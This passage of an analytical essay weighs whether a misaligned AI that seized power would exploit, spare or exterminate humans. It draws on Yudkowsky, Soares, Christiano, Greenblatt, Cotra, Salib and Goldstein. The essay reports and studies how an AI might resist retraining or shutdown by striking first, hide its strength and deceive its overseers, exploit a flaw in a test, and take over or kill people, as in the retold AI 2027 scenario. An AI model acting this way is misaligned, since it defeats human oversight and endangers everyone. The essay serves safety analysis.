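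Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to a stranger who asked for it, but that is no reason to expect he will. The website makes the same point with the example that anyone could keep a pile of 41 stones at home for next to nothing, but hardly anyone does. Some readers of the essay objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky had already answered that he wasn't calling Arnault mean. He argued that Arnault spends money on what he cares about, and that an AI that cared about people would likewise spare them some sunlight whatever the size of the solar system.

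The AI would refuse to trade Earth's sunlight for goods that people make if it could use the sunlight to make more itself. Suppose its machines could turn the sunlight into 77 units of whatever it wants, while people could turn the same sunlight into 5. The AI would have to give up 77 units to get those 5. The principle of comparative advantage shows that even a producer who is worse at everything can gain from trade, but it doesn't help people here because it assumes they keep the resources they live on.

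However, an AI would give up far less energy by keeping people alive than by leaving Earth its sunlight. The sunlight that reaches Earth comes to about 22 megawatts per person, and hardly anyone's work would be worth that much energy to an AI with good machines. But a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of that sunlight. Even if growing food and heating shelters took a hundred times as much, each person would need 10 kilowatts, about 2,000 times less than 22 megawatts. An AI that wanted human work could keep people in shelters and still take the sunlight. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against the survival of forests and oceans than against the survival of people. The website makes the same argument about the 800 gigawatts as about the sunlight, that the AI would use them for people only if it preferred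 this to everything else it could do with them.

All of this assumes that the AI would want the whole Sun. Yudkowsky's simplest reason to expect this is that a company whose AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. A fault in the test kept the program from starting, but the model found another fault and used it to start the program and make it print the text. He concludes that training AIs on hard problems makes them tenacious. That seems right, but persistence at a set task is very different from wanting all the available energy. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work. By Gans's argument, the lazy AI would have a reason to hesitate, since the tireless one could take its resources.

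### A small cost cuts both ways

An AI that spared people would give up more than sunlight. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) points out that the AI could also burn the biosphere, meaning all living things, as fuel. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all of it would give the AI about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on Earth, an amount the Sun emits in less than a thousandth of a second. But an AI confined to Earth can't yet collect most of the Sun's output, and Soares thinks that even a brief head start matters. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so a probe that leaves earlier can reach more of them.

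Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, replied below Soares's post that such arguments need numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. With so little to gain, even the AI's weak preferences would decide whether people survived. It would spare them if it had a faint wish to keep them alive, but kill them if it slightly disliked them or had a minor project that needed the whole planet, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, much lower than Soares would.

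A billionth of an AI's resources could also be a large amount. If the AI could reach a few billion galaxies, a billionth would be several galaxies, each with roughly a hundred billion stars. Whether it would give them up depends on whether it cares about the proportion of its resources it loses or the absolute amount. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible cares about the absolute amount, so it would want to keep even the smallest part. Later in the discussion, Soares explained that his post was only about AIs that are completely indifferent to people, and that the claim that AIs will be this indifferent needs a separate argument.

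### People as makers of rival AIs

Soares thinks that even people too weak to fight a superintelligence could threaten it, because they would have shown that they can build one and might go on to build its equal. To prevent that without killing anyone, the AI would have to watch everybody for as long as humans existed, including clever people trying to evade it. Soares thinks it would be easier to take humans apart for materials. MIRI argues that an AI with an easy way to get rid of all rivals permanently would probably use it.

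Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher who took part in the same discussion, thought that an AI able to fill the solar system with machines could easily guard humanity. It could assign several superintelligent police to each person, who would use little energy compared with the person's own upkeep and could also run the shelters. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise argues that an AI with a large enough advantage could keep humanity alive using few of its resources, despite any danger people might pose later. The AI might not need to watch everyone closely, because building a rival with current methods would take huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. If the AI controlled the factories and power stations, it could withhold both.

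A single failure by the guards could let a rival AI emerge, though, and extermination would remove that risk permanently. An AI with no other reason to keep people would therefore kill them, even if guarding them took little effort. But people would still be worth keeping if they produced more than it took to maintain and guard them. The threat of a rival AI thus makes exploitation less worthwhile, but it makes extermination the better choice only if people produce little or if guarding them is much harder than Shulman supposes.

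### How cheap killing would be

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people. Each week they would do nearly 200 years of thinking. Experiments would slow them down, but MIRI expects them to need few and to work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster tests. They would hide their strength until they could strike decisively. They could also prepare several attacks at once, and only one would have to work.

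Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, is more sceptical. He argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out the species would not be easy. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the research as finding that extinction is possible but extremely difficult. Nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to cause it, and pandemics are a bigger threat. This is good evidence about an AI limited to known weapons. It bears less on an AI that can invent new ones, and hardly at all on an AI that takes the sunlight, which would not need to hunt down the last survivors.

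A failed attempt is most dangerous to the AI while it is still weak. If it released a pandemic that killed nine people in ten, the survivors would know they had an enemy, and some of them might still be able to bomb data centres or cut off the power. The AI would also lose the workers who kept its hardware running. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, adds that it might spare people to keep human allies for a while. But he thinks weaker AIs would kill a larger share of humanity during a takeover, since they would find it harder to win without doing so.

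People are unlikely to be both a serious threat to an AI and easy for it to kill. An AI that can barely hold on to power has much to fear from people but would struggle to exterminate them. That fear would mostly disappear once it could kill everyone in an afternoon. It would have the strongest reason to kill people as a threat somewhere between these extremes, when it is strong enough to succeed but not yet strong enough to guard them easily. A superintelligence might pass through that stage quickly, but passing through it once could be enough for it to destroy humanity.

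### Law among AIs

Thompson hoped that several equally strong AIs would compete for human subjects by taking less from them. Another hope is that AIs would need property rights to deal with one another, and would extend those rights to people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect each other's property and ignore everyone else's, just as people ignored the property rights of the dodo and, until fairly recently, those of humans from other cultures.

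Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that other AIs would see an AI as a risky partner because it had robbed its own makers, since people don't conclude that a farmer is a thief when he takes eggs from his hens. They also expect AIs to have better ways of judging each other than reputation. AIs might inspect one another's inner workings, or jointly build another AI that both sides trusted. People could not safely take part in these arrangements, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one made to cheat them.

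One argument compares a future in which people still own most of the world to a city that by law belongs to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options, and the human residents have to carry them out. Nobody can say when this arrangement would collapse, but it surely would. The example is convincing about ownership and power, but it does not show that people who lost control would also die, because the mice could lose the city and still live in it. Whether people would survive depends on what the new owners wanted to do with the world and how quickly they wanted to do it.

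### Death as a side effect

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that very smart machines would rearrange the world for their own purposes "and we die as a side effect". MIRI compares this to clearing a building site, which kills the crabgrass even though nobody hates it. Its researchers think machines able to copy themselves could produce enough waste and heat to make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

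A rough calculation supports the claim, provided that the machines multiply fast enough. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power. Ten doublings would bring this to about 20,000 terawatts, or a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If the energy came from a source such as nuclear fusion, which adds heat to the planet, temperatures would rise by around 10°C. Machines that doubled their energy use every two weeks would reach that level in under five months, and a few more doublings would boil the oceans. The website suggests that an AI might boil them anyway, to cool its computers.

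Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could put people in shelters while it ruined the planet outside, which would take fewer resources than preserving Earth. Christiano also guessed a delay of about a month, or only hours or days on the view he attributes to MIRI, in which everything happens much faster. An AI that could build faster would kill people by accident sooner, but it would also lose less time by moving them out of the way first.

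A delay of days could still be too long for an AI with rivals. If two AIs are racing to claim the same asteroids, the one that stops to build shelters for people may lose its share to the one that doesn't, even though the delay barely reduces what the two could get together. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Thompson counts rivalry between AIs among people's protections, but it could instead lead to their deaths unless the AIs can agree to slow down.

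Greenblatt roughly estimates the likelihood of different routes to human extinction, in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If misaligned AIs take over, he thinks there is a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. He adds 4% for AIs that actively want people dead or want to do something to them that amounts to killing. If expansion does not cause extinction, he estimates a 5% chance that AIs exterminate humanity to win or keep power. Together these come to slightly under 25%, and his overall estimate for extinction is about 25%. Including outcomes in which only some people die, he expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive.

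These estimates are far below what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, mostly because of a disagreement about what AIs will want. Greenblatt thinks AIs would probably have at least a slight reason to spare people, either because they cared a little about them or because someone else would reward them for it. He too thinks that if AIs held all the power and had no such reason, everyone would die, most likely as a by-product of industrial growth.

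## The view that humans would be kept only until machines can replace them

Thompson and Yudkowsky could both be right, but about different years. In the earlier example, taxing people brought an AI 40 units a year. Suppose that machines using the same land and energy would bring it only 5 this year, but that their output doubles annually. They would match the people after three years and produce twice as much after four. An AI that cared only about output would do best to tax people for the first three years, but after that it would lose output by keeping them. Good treatment while the AI still needed people would then be no sign of how it would treat them afterwards.

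### What AI still needs people for

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed in early 2026 that forecasters try to predict when AIs will no longer need humans. She considers AIs self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. She argues that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would not survive either.

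The AIs would first have to stay switched on, so robots would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power stations and data centres. To multiply, the AIs could at first make their code more efficient and fit more copies on the same hardware, but later they would need new chips. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto them, and build more data centres and power stations. As this industry grew, the AIs would also have to replace materials that ran short and cope with the heat and pollution it caused.

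People do much of this work today, and where a machine does it, someone usually has to load or fix it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how hard these workers would be to replace. Lee mentions the workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and those who move through crawl spaces to connect them. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there. Chip factories depend on thousands of people in Taiwan who know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on such knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

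Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. That is around 1% of humanity or less, so dependence on human work would not by itself protect most people. But an AI would find it hard to keep only the people it needed, because they eat food that others grow and would probably stop working if it started killing their families.

An AI might not have to be completely self-sufficient before it got rid of humans. With enough robots to keep the power on, it could run on existing chips while it learned to make new ones. The risk is that the old chips would wear out before it succeeded. A cautious AI could reduce that risk by withdrawing people from one factory at a time and seeing what broke.

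For now, even well-funded companies run by humans struggle to expand AI's hardware. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that further growth is held back by shortages of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, and by waits for grid connections and permits. Its *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects of all kinds are stuck in connection queues, and estimates that better grid technology and rule changes could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. An AI in power could change the rules quickly, but it would still need someone to make the transformers.

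### How soon machines could do the work

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI in the next twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra believes factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She thinks the robots aren't very useful yet more because of their software than their hardware, and that better AI would fix this. Lee thinks the hardware is a problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. A human body also works for decades and heals when it's cut, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

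Lee is cautious because simpler machines have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the conversation, he saw delivery robots taking lunch to people at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They were boxes on wheels that drove at four miles an hour, and he thought they needed no major hardware breakthrough. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

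Fast growth could make up for a small start. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production annually, after ten years they would be making about ten million a year and would have made about 20 million in total. That total is near the low end of the number of people Cotra thinks AI needs now, but it would help her case only if the robots lasted.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives robot prices that make such growth look affordable. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. But if it broke down every week, as Lee fears, it would do about $5,000 worth of work between breakdowns, and it would never pay for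 itself if each repair cost more than that.

An AI ruler would need people from the time it took power until it became self-sufficient. If it took power in 2030, that would be about six years on Cotra's ten-year forecast and more than four decades on Lee's median forecast. The AI could probably shorten the longer period, because part of the delay Lee expects comes from regulators and thin profit margins, which would not constrain an AI in charge.

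### From directed workers to self-copying factories

Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, expect AI to set off an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines at an accelerating rate. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they divide it into three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Next come autonomous replicators, which are robots and factories that can make more of themselves without people. Finally, machines build things with atomic precision. They discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week, and how far natural resources would limit its growth.

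People would be most useful to an AI in the first phase. Lee and Cotra both imagine workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. An unskilled worker could then do much of what now takes a trained electrician, so each person might produce a larger surplus than ever before. But workers would have less bargaining power, because any other able-bodied person with the same equipment could replace them.

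People could also help the machines multiply. If a robot economy doubled every year by itself, but every nine months when it could trade with people, then after three years it would have grown sixteenfold with trade instead of eightfold. Half of everything the AI then had would be due to people, even if it never taxed them. Once the robot economy was hundreds of times the size of the human one, trade with people would barely affect its growth.

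Nobody knows how long each phase would last. A commenter on Forethought's written account, *The Industrial Explosion*, objects that it underrates superintelligence because it bases its fastest doubling times on living things. The commenter sees no reason why evolution should have found the fastest possible ones. Cotra also thinks AI might skip most of the robots. Superintelligent systems could direct people in laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and AI's dependence on people might then end before anyone had built a good robot hand.

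### The Race ending of "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tell this sequence as a story with dates. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to surpass people at every mental task. People lose control in one of the story's two endings, called Race.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, sees warning signs that its AI researcher, Agent-4, is misaligned, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. It designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but people could probably still shut it down. It therefore works through ordinary politics, giving good advice and trading favours.

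In 2028 Agent-5 needs factories. The United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones with few rules. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI go to work there for huge salaries and company shares. Agent-5 guides them through every detail of construction by phone and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

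In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish but is really a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. By the end of that year, a few niche industries still sell things to the robot economy, while everyone else pretends to work or lives on a luxurious basic income. Most diseases have cures, and poverty has ended.

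By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months, Consensus-1 builds around the places where people live. In the middle of the year, it decides that people are too much in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that infect almost everyone without symptoms, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies, so the AI loses less of what people knew.

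In AI 2027, people lose the power to switch the AI off well before they stop being useful to it, and they survive for about half a year after they stop being useful. A short version on the AI 2027 website says that the AI kills everyone once it has built enough robots. In the full version, the robots mean that the AI no longer has a reason to keep people, but it kills them because it needs more space. If it had stopped growing in 2029, people might have kept collecting their basic income for a long time.

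The story contains almost no exploitation in Olson's sense. In 2028, people have probably already lost their last chance of keeping control, but Agent-5 still works through human governments and investors and gets the workers it needs through high salaries. By late 2029, when everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, people make hardly anything worth taking. Thompson's tax-collecting AI could exist only if AI gained the power to coerce people well before it had the robots to replace them. That would be more likely if Lee is right about robots and AI still becomes good at politics and weapons quickly.

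The programmer Vitalik Buterin doubts that the final strike would succeed. He argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that known measures could stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, and that continuous genetic sequencing would detect a weapon that spread quietly. A world close to building nanobots and surrounding the Sun with satellites could surely build such defences. This argument is convincing if people run the defences. In the scenario, though, AI advises the governments, runs the factories and has replaced much of the military, so it would probably run the disease monitoring as well.

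### What oil states suggest

People could lose their usefulness while other people still ruled them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A government with enough oil doesn't need that money. It has to pay to extract the oil and get it to port, but it gains nothing from a better school. Economists call the poor growth and poverty of many such countries the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion in untapped minerals, but an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

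Drago and Laine expect AI to bring every country the kind of resource curse that oil brought to some. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' work for money has no financial reason to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies reached the shares that oil provides in those two countries, the curse would be taking hold. They think it would be worse than the oil curse, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and because oil can't replace soldiers and officials.

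The point about revenue applies equally to an AI ruler, because a ruler who lives on machines has no encompassing interest in his subjects. Much of the rest of the argument applies only to human rulers who own AI. These rulers may face voters, or fear that taxing AI companies to support their citizens will let other states overtake them. Drago and Laine write that the powerful are likely to be human "at least for a while". Human rulers who live on oil can neglect people without removing them, because oil wells take up little land, but an AI whose factories doubled every year would soon want the land that people lived on.

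However, oil states differ widely in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's small circle kept the money.

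Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to the threat of revolt, which can make it worthwhile for a ruler to buy off his people. Drago and Laine reply that the ruler still has no economic reason to care about his people, that he can return to repression later, and that AI will let states detect nearly every threat and put down uprisings with drones. The last point matters most for an AI ruler, because its soldiers would never change sides. If fear made Oman generous, people could expect similar treatment from an AI for as long as they could hurt it. Fear of revolt explains less of the generosity in "AI 2027", where people get high salaries and then a basic income after they have probably lost their last chance of keeping control.

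Norway did well because it was already a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. A country could do the same with AI if its institutions stayed in charge, but they would be no help against an AI that had already taken control of them.

### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever schemed to take it. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because institutions can't work without them. The paper argues that this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. States need taxpayers, officials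 and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police, and those people can refuse orders.

Each of these people could lose their place through ordinary competition. A company that insists on human workers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human soldiers falls behind its rivals. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. People could grow richer but have less and less say as the economy boomed and public services improved, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines have outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them.

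A basic income might not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens have some power over a state that relies on their taxes, but that this power relationship reverses when they rely on the state for income. People would then depend entirely on the state's continued goodwill, just as it was losing its reasons to support them.

This argument is mostly about governments and companies that people still own, at least on paper. Nobody in it decides what to do with people, so it doesn't predict what a misaligned AI would choose. But if an AI took power after companies and armies had already replaced most of their people with machines, it would have few subjects worth taxing, and the stage in which it exploits humanity might never happen.

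### Would people build their own replacements?

An AI might expect to rule forever but to need people for only ten more years. Like one of Olson's rulers who expects to lose his throne, it would then repair roads that brought quick returns but wouldn't fund a school whose pupils would start work in fifteen years. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in ordinary economies, where companies and workers stop investing in a skill once they think machines will soon have it. People might therefore notice less investment in human skills well before machines could replace them.

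People who expect to die once the robots are finished have a strong reason to resist while the AI still needs them, for example by refusing to build the robots. They would have little reason to rely on a promise to look after them later, even from an AI with a long record of keeping its word, if they knew when it would stop needing them. The AI benefits from that record only while it needs people's trust.

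Lee doubts that people would accept orders through an earpiece, or at least hopes they wouldn't. In "AI 2027" they accept them because they don't know what is coming. Agent-5 pays well and is pleasant to talk to, and people trust AI more with every week that passes without incident. By then, the people still warning about AI have predicted several disasters that never happened.

Even people who knew they were building their own replacements might keep working. Suppose that 30 million people would need ten years to build the machines. If all contributed equally and one of them refused, the machines would arrive about ten seconds later, and that person would have given up a large salary for the delay. Organizers of a general strike face the same difficulty, and the AI could make it worse by paying more to anyone who stayed.

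As machines took over more of the work, the remaining workers would find it easier to act together. If only a few thousand technicians could repair the chipmaking machines, they might stop the whole project by walking out. But such a small group would also be easier to bribe or threaten. Cotra considers this one of the main reasons to track how many people AI needs. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could attempt a takeover with a few people it had coerced and a few willing defectors.

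People could also prolong their usefulness by keeping certain jobs for themselves. Cotra points out that an AI's self-sufficiency depends on where people have put it to work as well as on what it can do. Even an AI that could run every power station might have too few robots in place to take over if everyone died while people were still running them. Cotra expects this protection to be short-lived. Once AI can do all the work of producing AI, she thinks, the companies that make AI and chips will race to automate that work because automation is faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or habit will delay them by more than a couple of years.

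## The view that humans would survive for reasons other than their labour

Even if machines did every job, people might survive for reasons other than their labour. They might be able to hurt an AI that attacked them, or own property under laws that the AI had reason to uphold. The AI might care about them slightly, or have no use for the places where they live. Retired people already live without working, on pensions and savings that nobody seizes. But they rely for protection on courts, voters and relatives, who may be unable to constrain an AI in power.

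### Rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people could avoid a war with misaligned AIs by giving them the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which companies already have. Their argument concerns AIs of roughly human ability, which would have some chance of defeating humanity but could not be sure of winning.

Today an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company gains by retraining or replacing it, and the police and courts would back the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first, which gives people more reason to shut it down. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side either attacks, trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own plans.

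| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. It therefore attacks whatever humans do, and they attack for the same reason. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side ends up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to destroy it if they can.

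An obvious remedy would be a law against needlessly deleting or retraining AIs. In Salib and Goldstein's example, owners can still make the AI work for them, but under the law the AI gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans get 3,500. The AI obeys because rebelling would bring it only 1,000, and humans keep exploiting it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. Humans are then in the position of Olson's stationary bandit, and the AI is in the position of the population he taxes.

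This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from rebelling. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave it alone, and then it would attack. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the law would last, because every improvement in its treatment would come at people's expense.

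Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court to enforce the deal, a buyer who took the vaccine and withheld the computing time would get a payoff of 5 instead of 3, so neither side would risk trading. If a court could enforce the deal, cheating would bring only 2. Courts can enforce small deals like this one, but nobody could enforce a treaty in which both sides promised never to attack, because the winner of a war could abolish the courts.

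The rights raise the payoff from peace and leave the payoffs from attacking unchanged. Attacking a peaceful trading partner still brings 5,000, but it ends the trade. After 1,667 deals worth 3 to each side, each has earned 5,001, so trading is the better choice. An AI that expects people to attack should still attack, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Peace and war are now both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people could still dominate AIs, because giving up that advantage would show that people intend to trade.

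Their calculation leaves out impatience, which they say would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if the AI is too impatient, even an endless series of deals would not be enough. With a discount factor of δ from one deal to the next, such a series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides make one deal a day, that threshold is equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.8 a year, which a patient AI would easily meet, but if they make only one deal a year, hardly any AI would be patient enough.

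Trade must also remain worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI might buy resources from people for a while, but that in the long run it would have to want their labour, so their proposal depends partly on labour. It also depends on the damage people could do in a war. They suggest, for example, a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humanity were about to lose. This wouldn't deter an AI that could win instantly and with almost no losses. They write that we "are dead either way" if the first AI to qualify for rights is that strong.

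Rights could even help an AI become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would give an AI these rights only on the condition that it fulfils certain duties, such as disclosing how it uses its computing power and not improving itself without human oversight. But these duties would restrain the AI only while people could still take its property away.

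### Bargaining with a stronger side

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of why states fight. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing on a split beforehand. If an AI has a 70% chance of winning 100 units and the war would destroy 20 of them, the AI can expect 56 units from fighting (0.7 × 80) and humans can expect 24. Both sides would prefer a split of, say, 65 to 35, and humans would get their share without having to work for the AI.

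Wars still happen, sometimes because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI and humans each put their own chances at 70%, each will demand at least 56, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs because scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, no war of this kind has taken place, and many people may go on thinking of AIs as docile tools.

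The growth of AI's power is a harder problem. If the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war today but will have a 90% chance in five years, people can expect 56 from a war now and only 8 from a war later. Whatever the AI promises today, in five years it will have little reason to leave them much more than 8. People therefore have a reason to attack now, and an AI that knows this has a reason to attack first. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a similar shift in power. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI abilities grow.

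Both sides might also find it hard to keep a war limited. Human armies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each side has its own to lose. An AI may have no civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, which would at least give both sides a border to respect.

This kind of peace requires people to be dangerous to the AI, but exploitation does not. Olson's ruler treats his subjects better when he is secure, but in the bargaining model people get less as the AI becomes more secure. If the AI is certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, it can expect to get all 100 units by fighting, so people have nothing to offer it in exchange for peace. Goldstein accepts this and applies the model only to AIs with roughly human-level power.

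### Law among AIs of unequal strength

Humans who posed no threat to AIs might still be protected if the AIs were dangerous to one another. Some critics of the usual takeover story argue that AIs of unequal strength would want laws that protect the weak, because each AI could expect newer models to overtake it. Similarly, societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty, although the old could hardly resist, partly because younger people expect to be old one day. On this view, humans are an early generation in a long series. Later generations would respect humans' property because they want the same protection themselves, and humans would live on rents, dividends and pensions.

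This would protect people better the less they owned. If they owned 1% of everything, AIs that seized it would become only about 1% richer, which would hardly be worth even a small risk to their own property. If people owned 90%, the AIs could become ten times as rich. People own nearly everything today, so AIs would be most tempted to break the law when they first became able to. If people survived that period, they would be safer later, when they owned only a small share.

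The AIs could also protect only one another's property, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Goldstein's work on limited war gives some support to this. Limits hold best when they follow a line that everyone can see, such as a coastline, and the line between humans and AIs is very easy to see. AIs could therefore rob humans without giving each other much reason to worry about their own property. This would be harder if people held shares in AI-owned companies and AIs held shares in human-owned ones, because robbing people would then disrupt the AIs' own property.

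An AI far stronger than all the others would not expect anyone to overtake it, and nobody could enforce the law against it. A ruler who exploits people, by contrast, would protect them even if no law required him to.

### A very small amount of care

A single all-powerful AI might still spare people if it cared about them. Christiano thinks even a faint preference could be enough. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on many odd causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that created it.

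In another exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures, though nobody designed them to. An AI that learned from human writing, and whose trainers rewarded it for treating people well, seems at least as likely to become slightly kind as humans were.

Soares thinks an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubts this would help the humans who exist. People who set out to preserve nature might end up changing it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that liked humans might likewise replace them with versions it liked better. Even an AI that wanted to give people what they want could do great harm, for example by granting wishes that only the most careful people would survive. Soares believes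 getting an AI to care about people even slightly, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely.

He gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of those that remain are there because people enjoy having them around. This supports Christiano as well, since people do keep animals that are no longer useful. But it also shows that affection may preserve a species only in far smaller numbers than before.

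Christiano argues convincingly that an AI would need to care only slightly about humans to keep them alive. It is much less clear that the AI would care in the right way, and one example of a kind species is too little evidence to say how often such care arises. Soares himself does not claim high confidence that humanity would be left with nothing, and allows that an AI might record people's brains and sell the records to aliens.

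This kind of survival depends on the AI giving human welfare some weight, whereas exploitation could keep people alive even if the AI gave it none. But people would not have to be useful or dangerous to the AI, so the protection could last however strong the AI became. It might even work better with one AI than with several, because an AI without rivals would risk less by taking the time to move people out of the way.

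### How many people a takeover would kill

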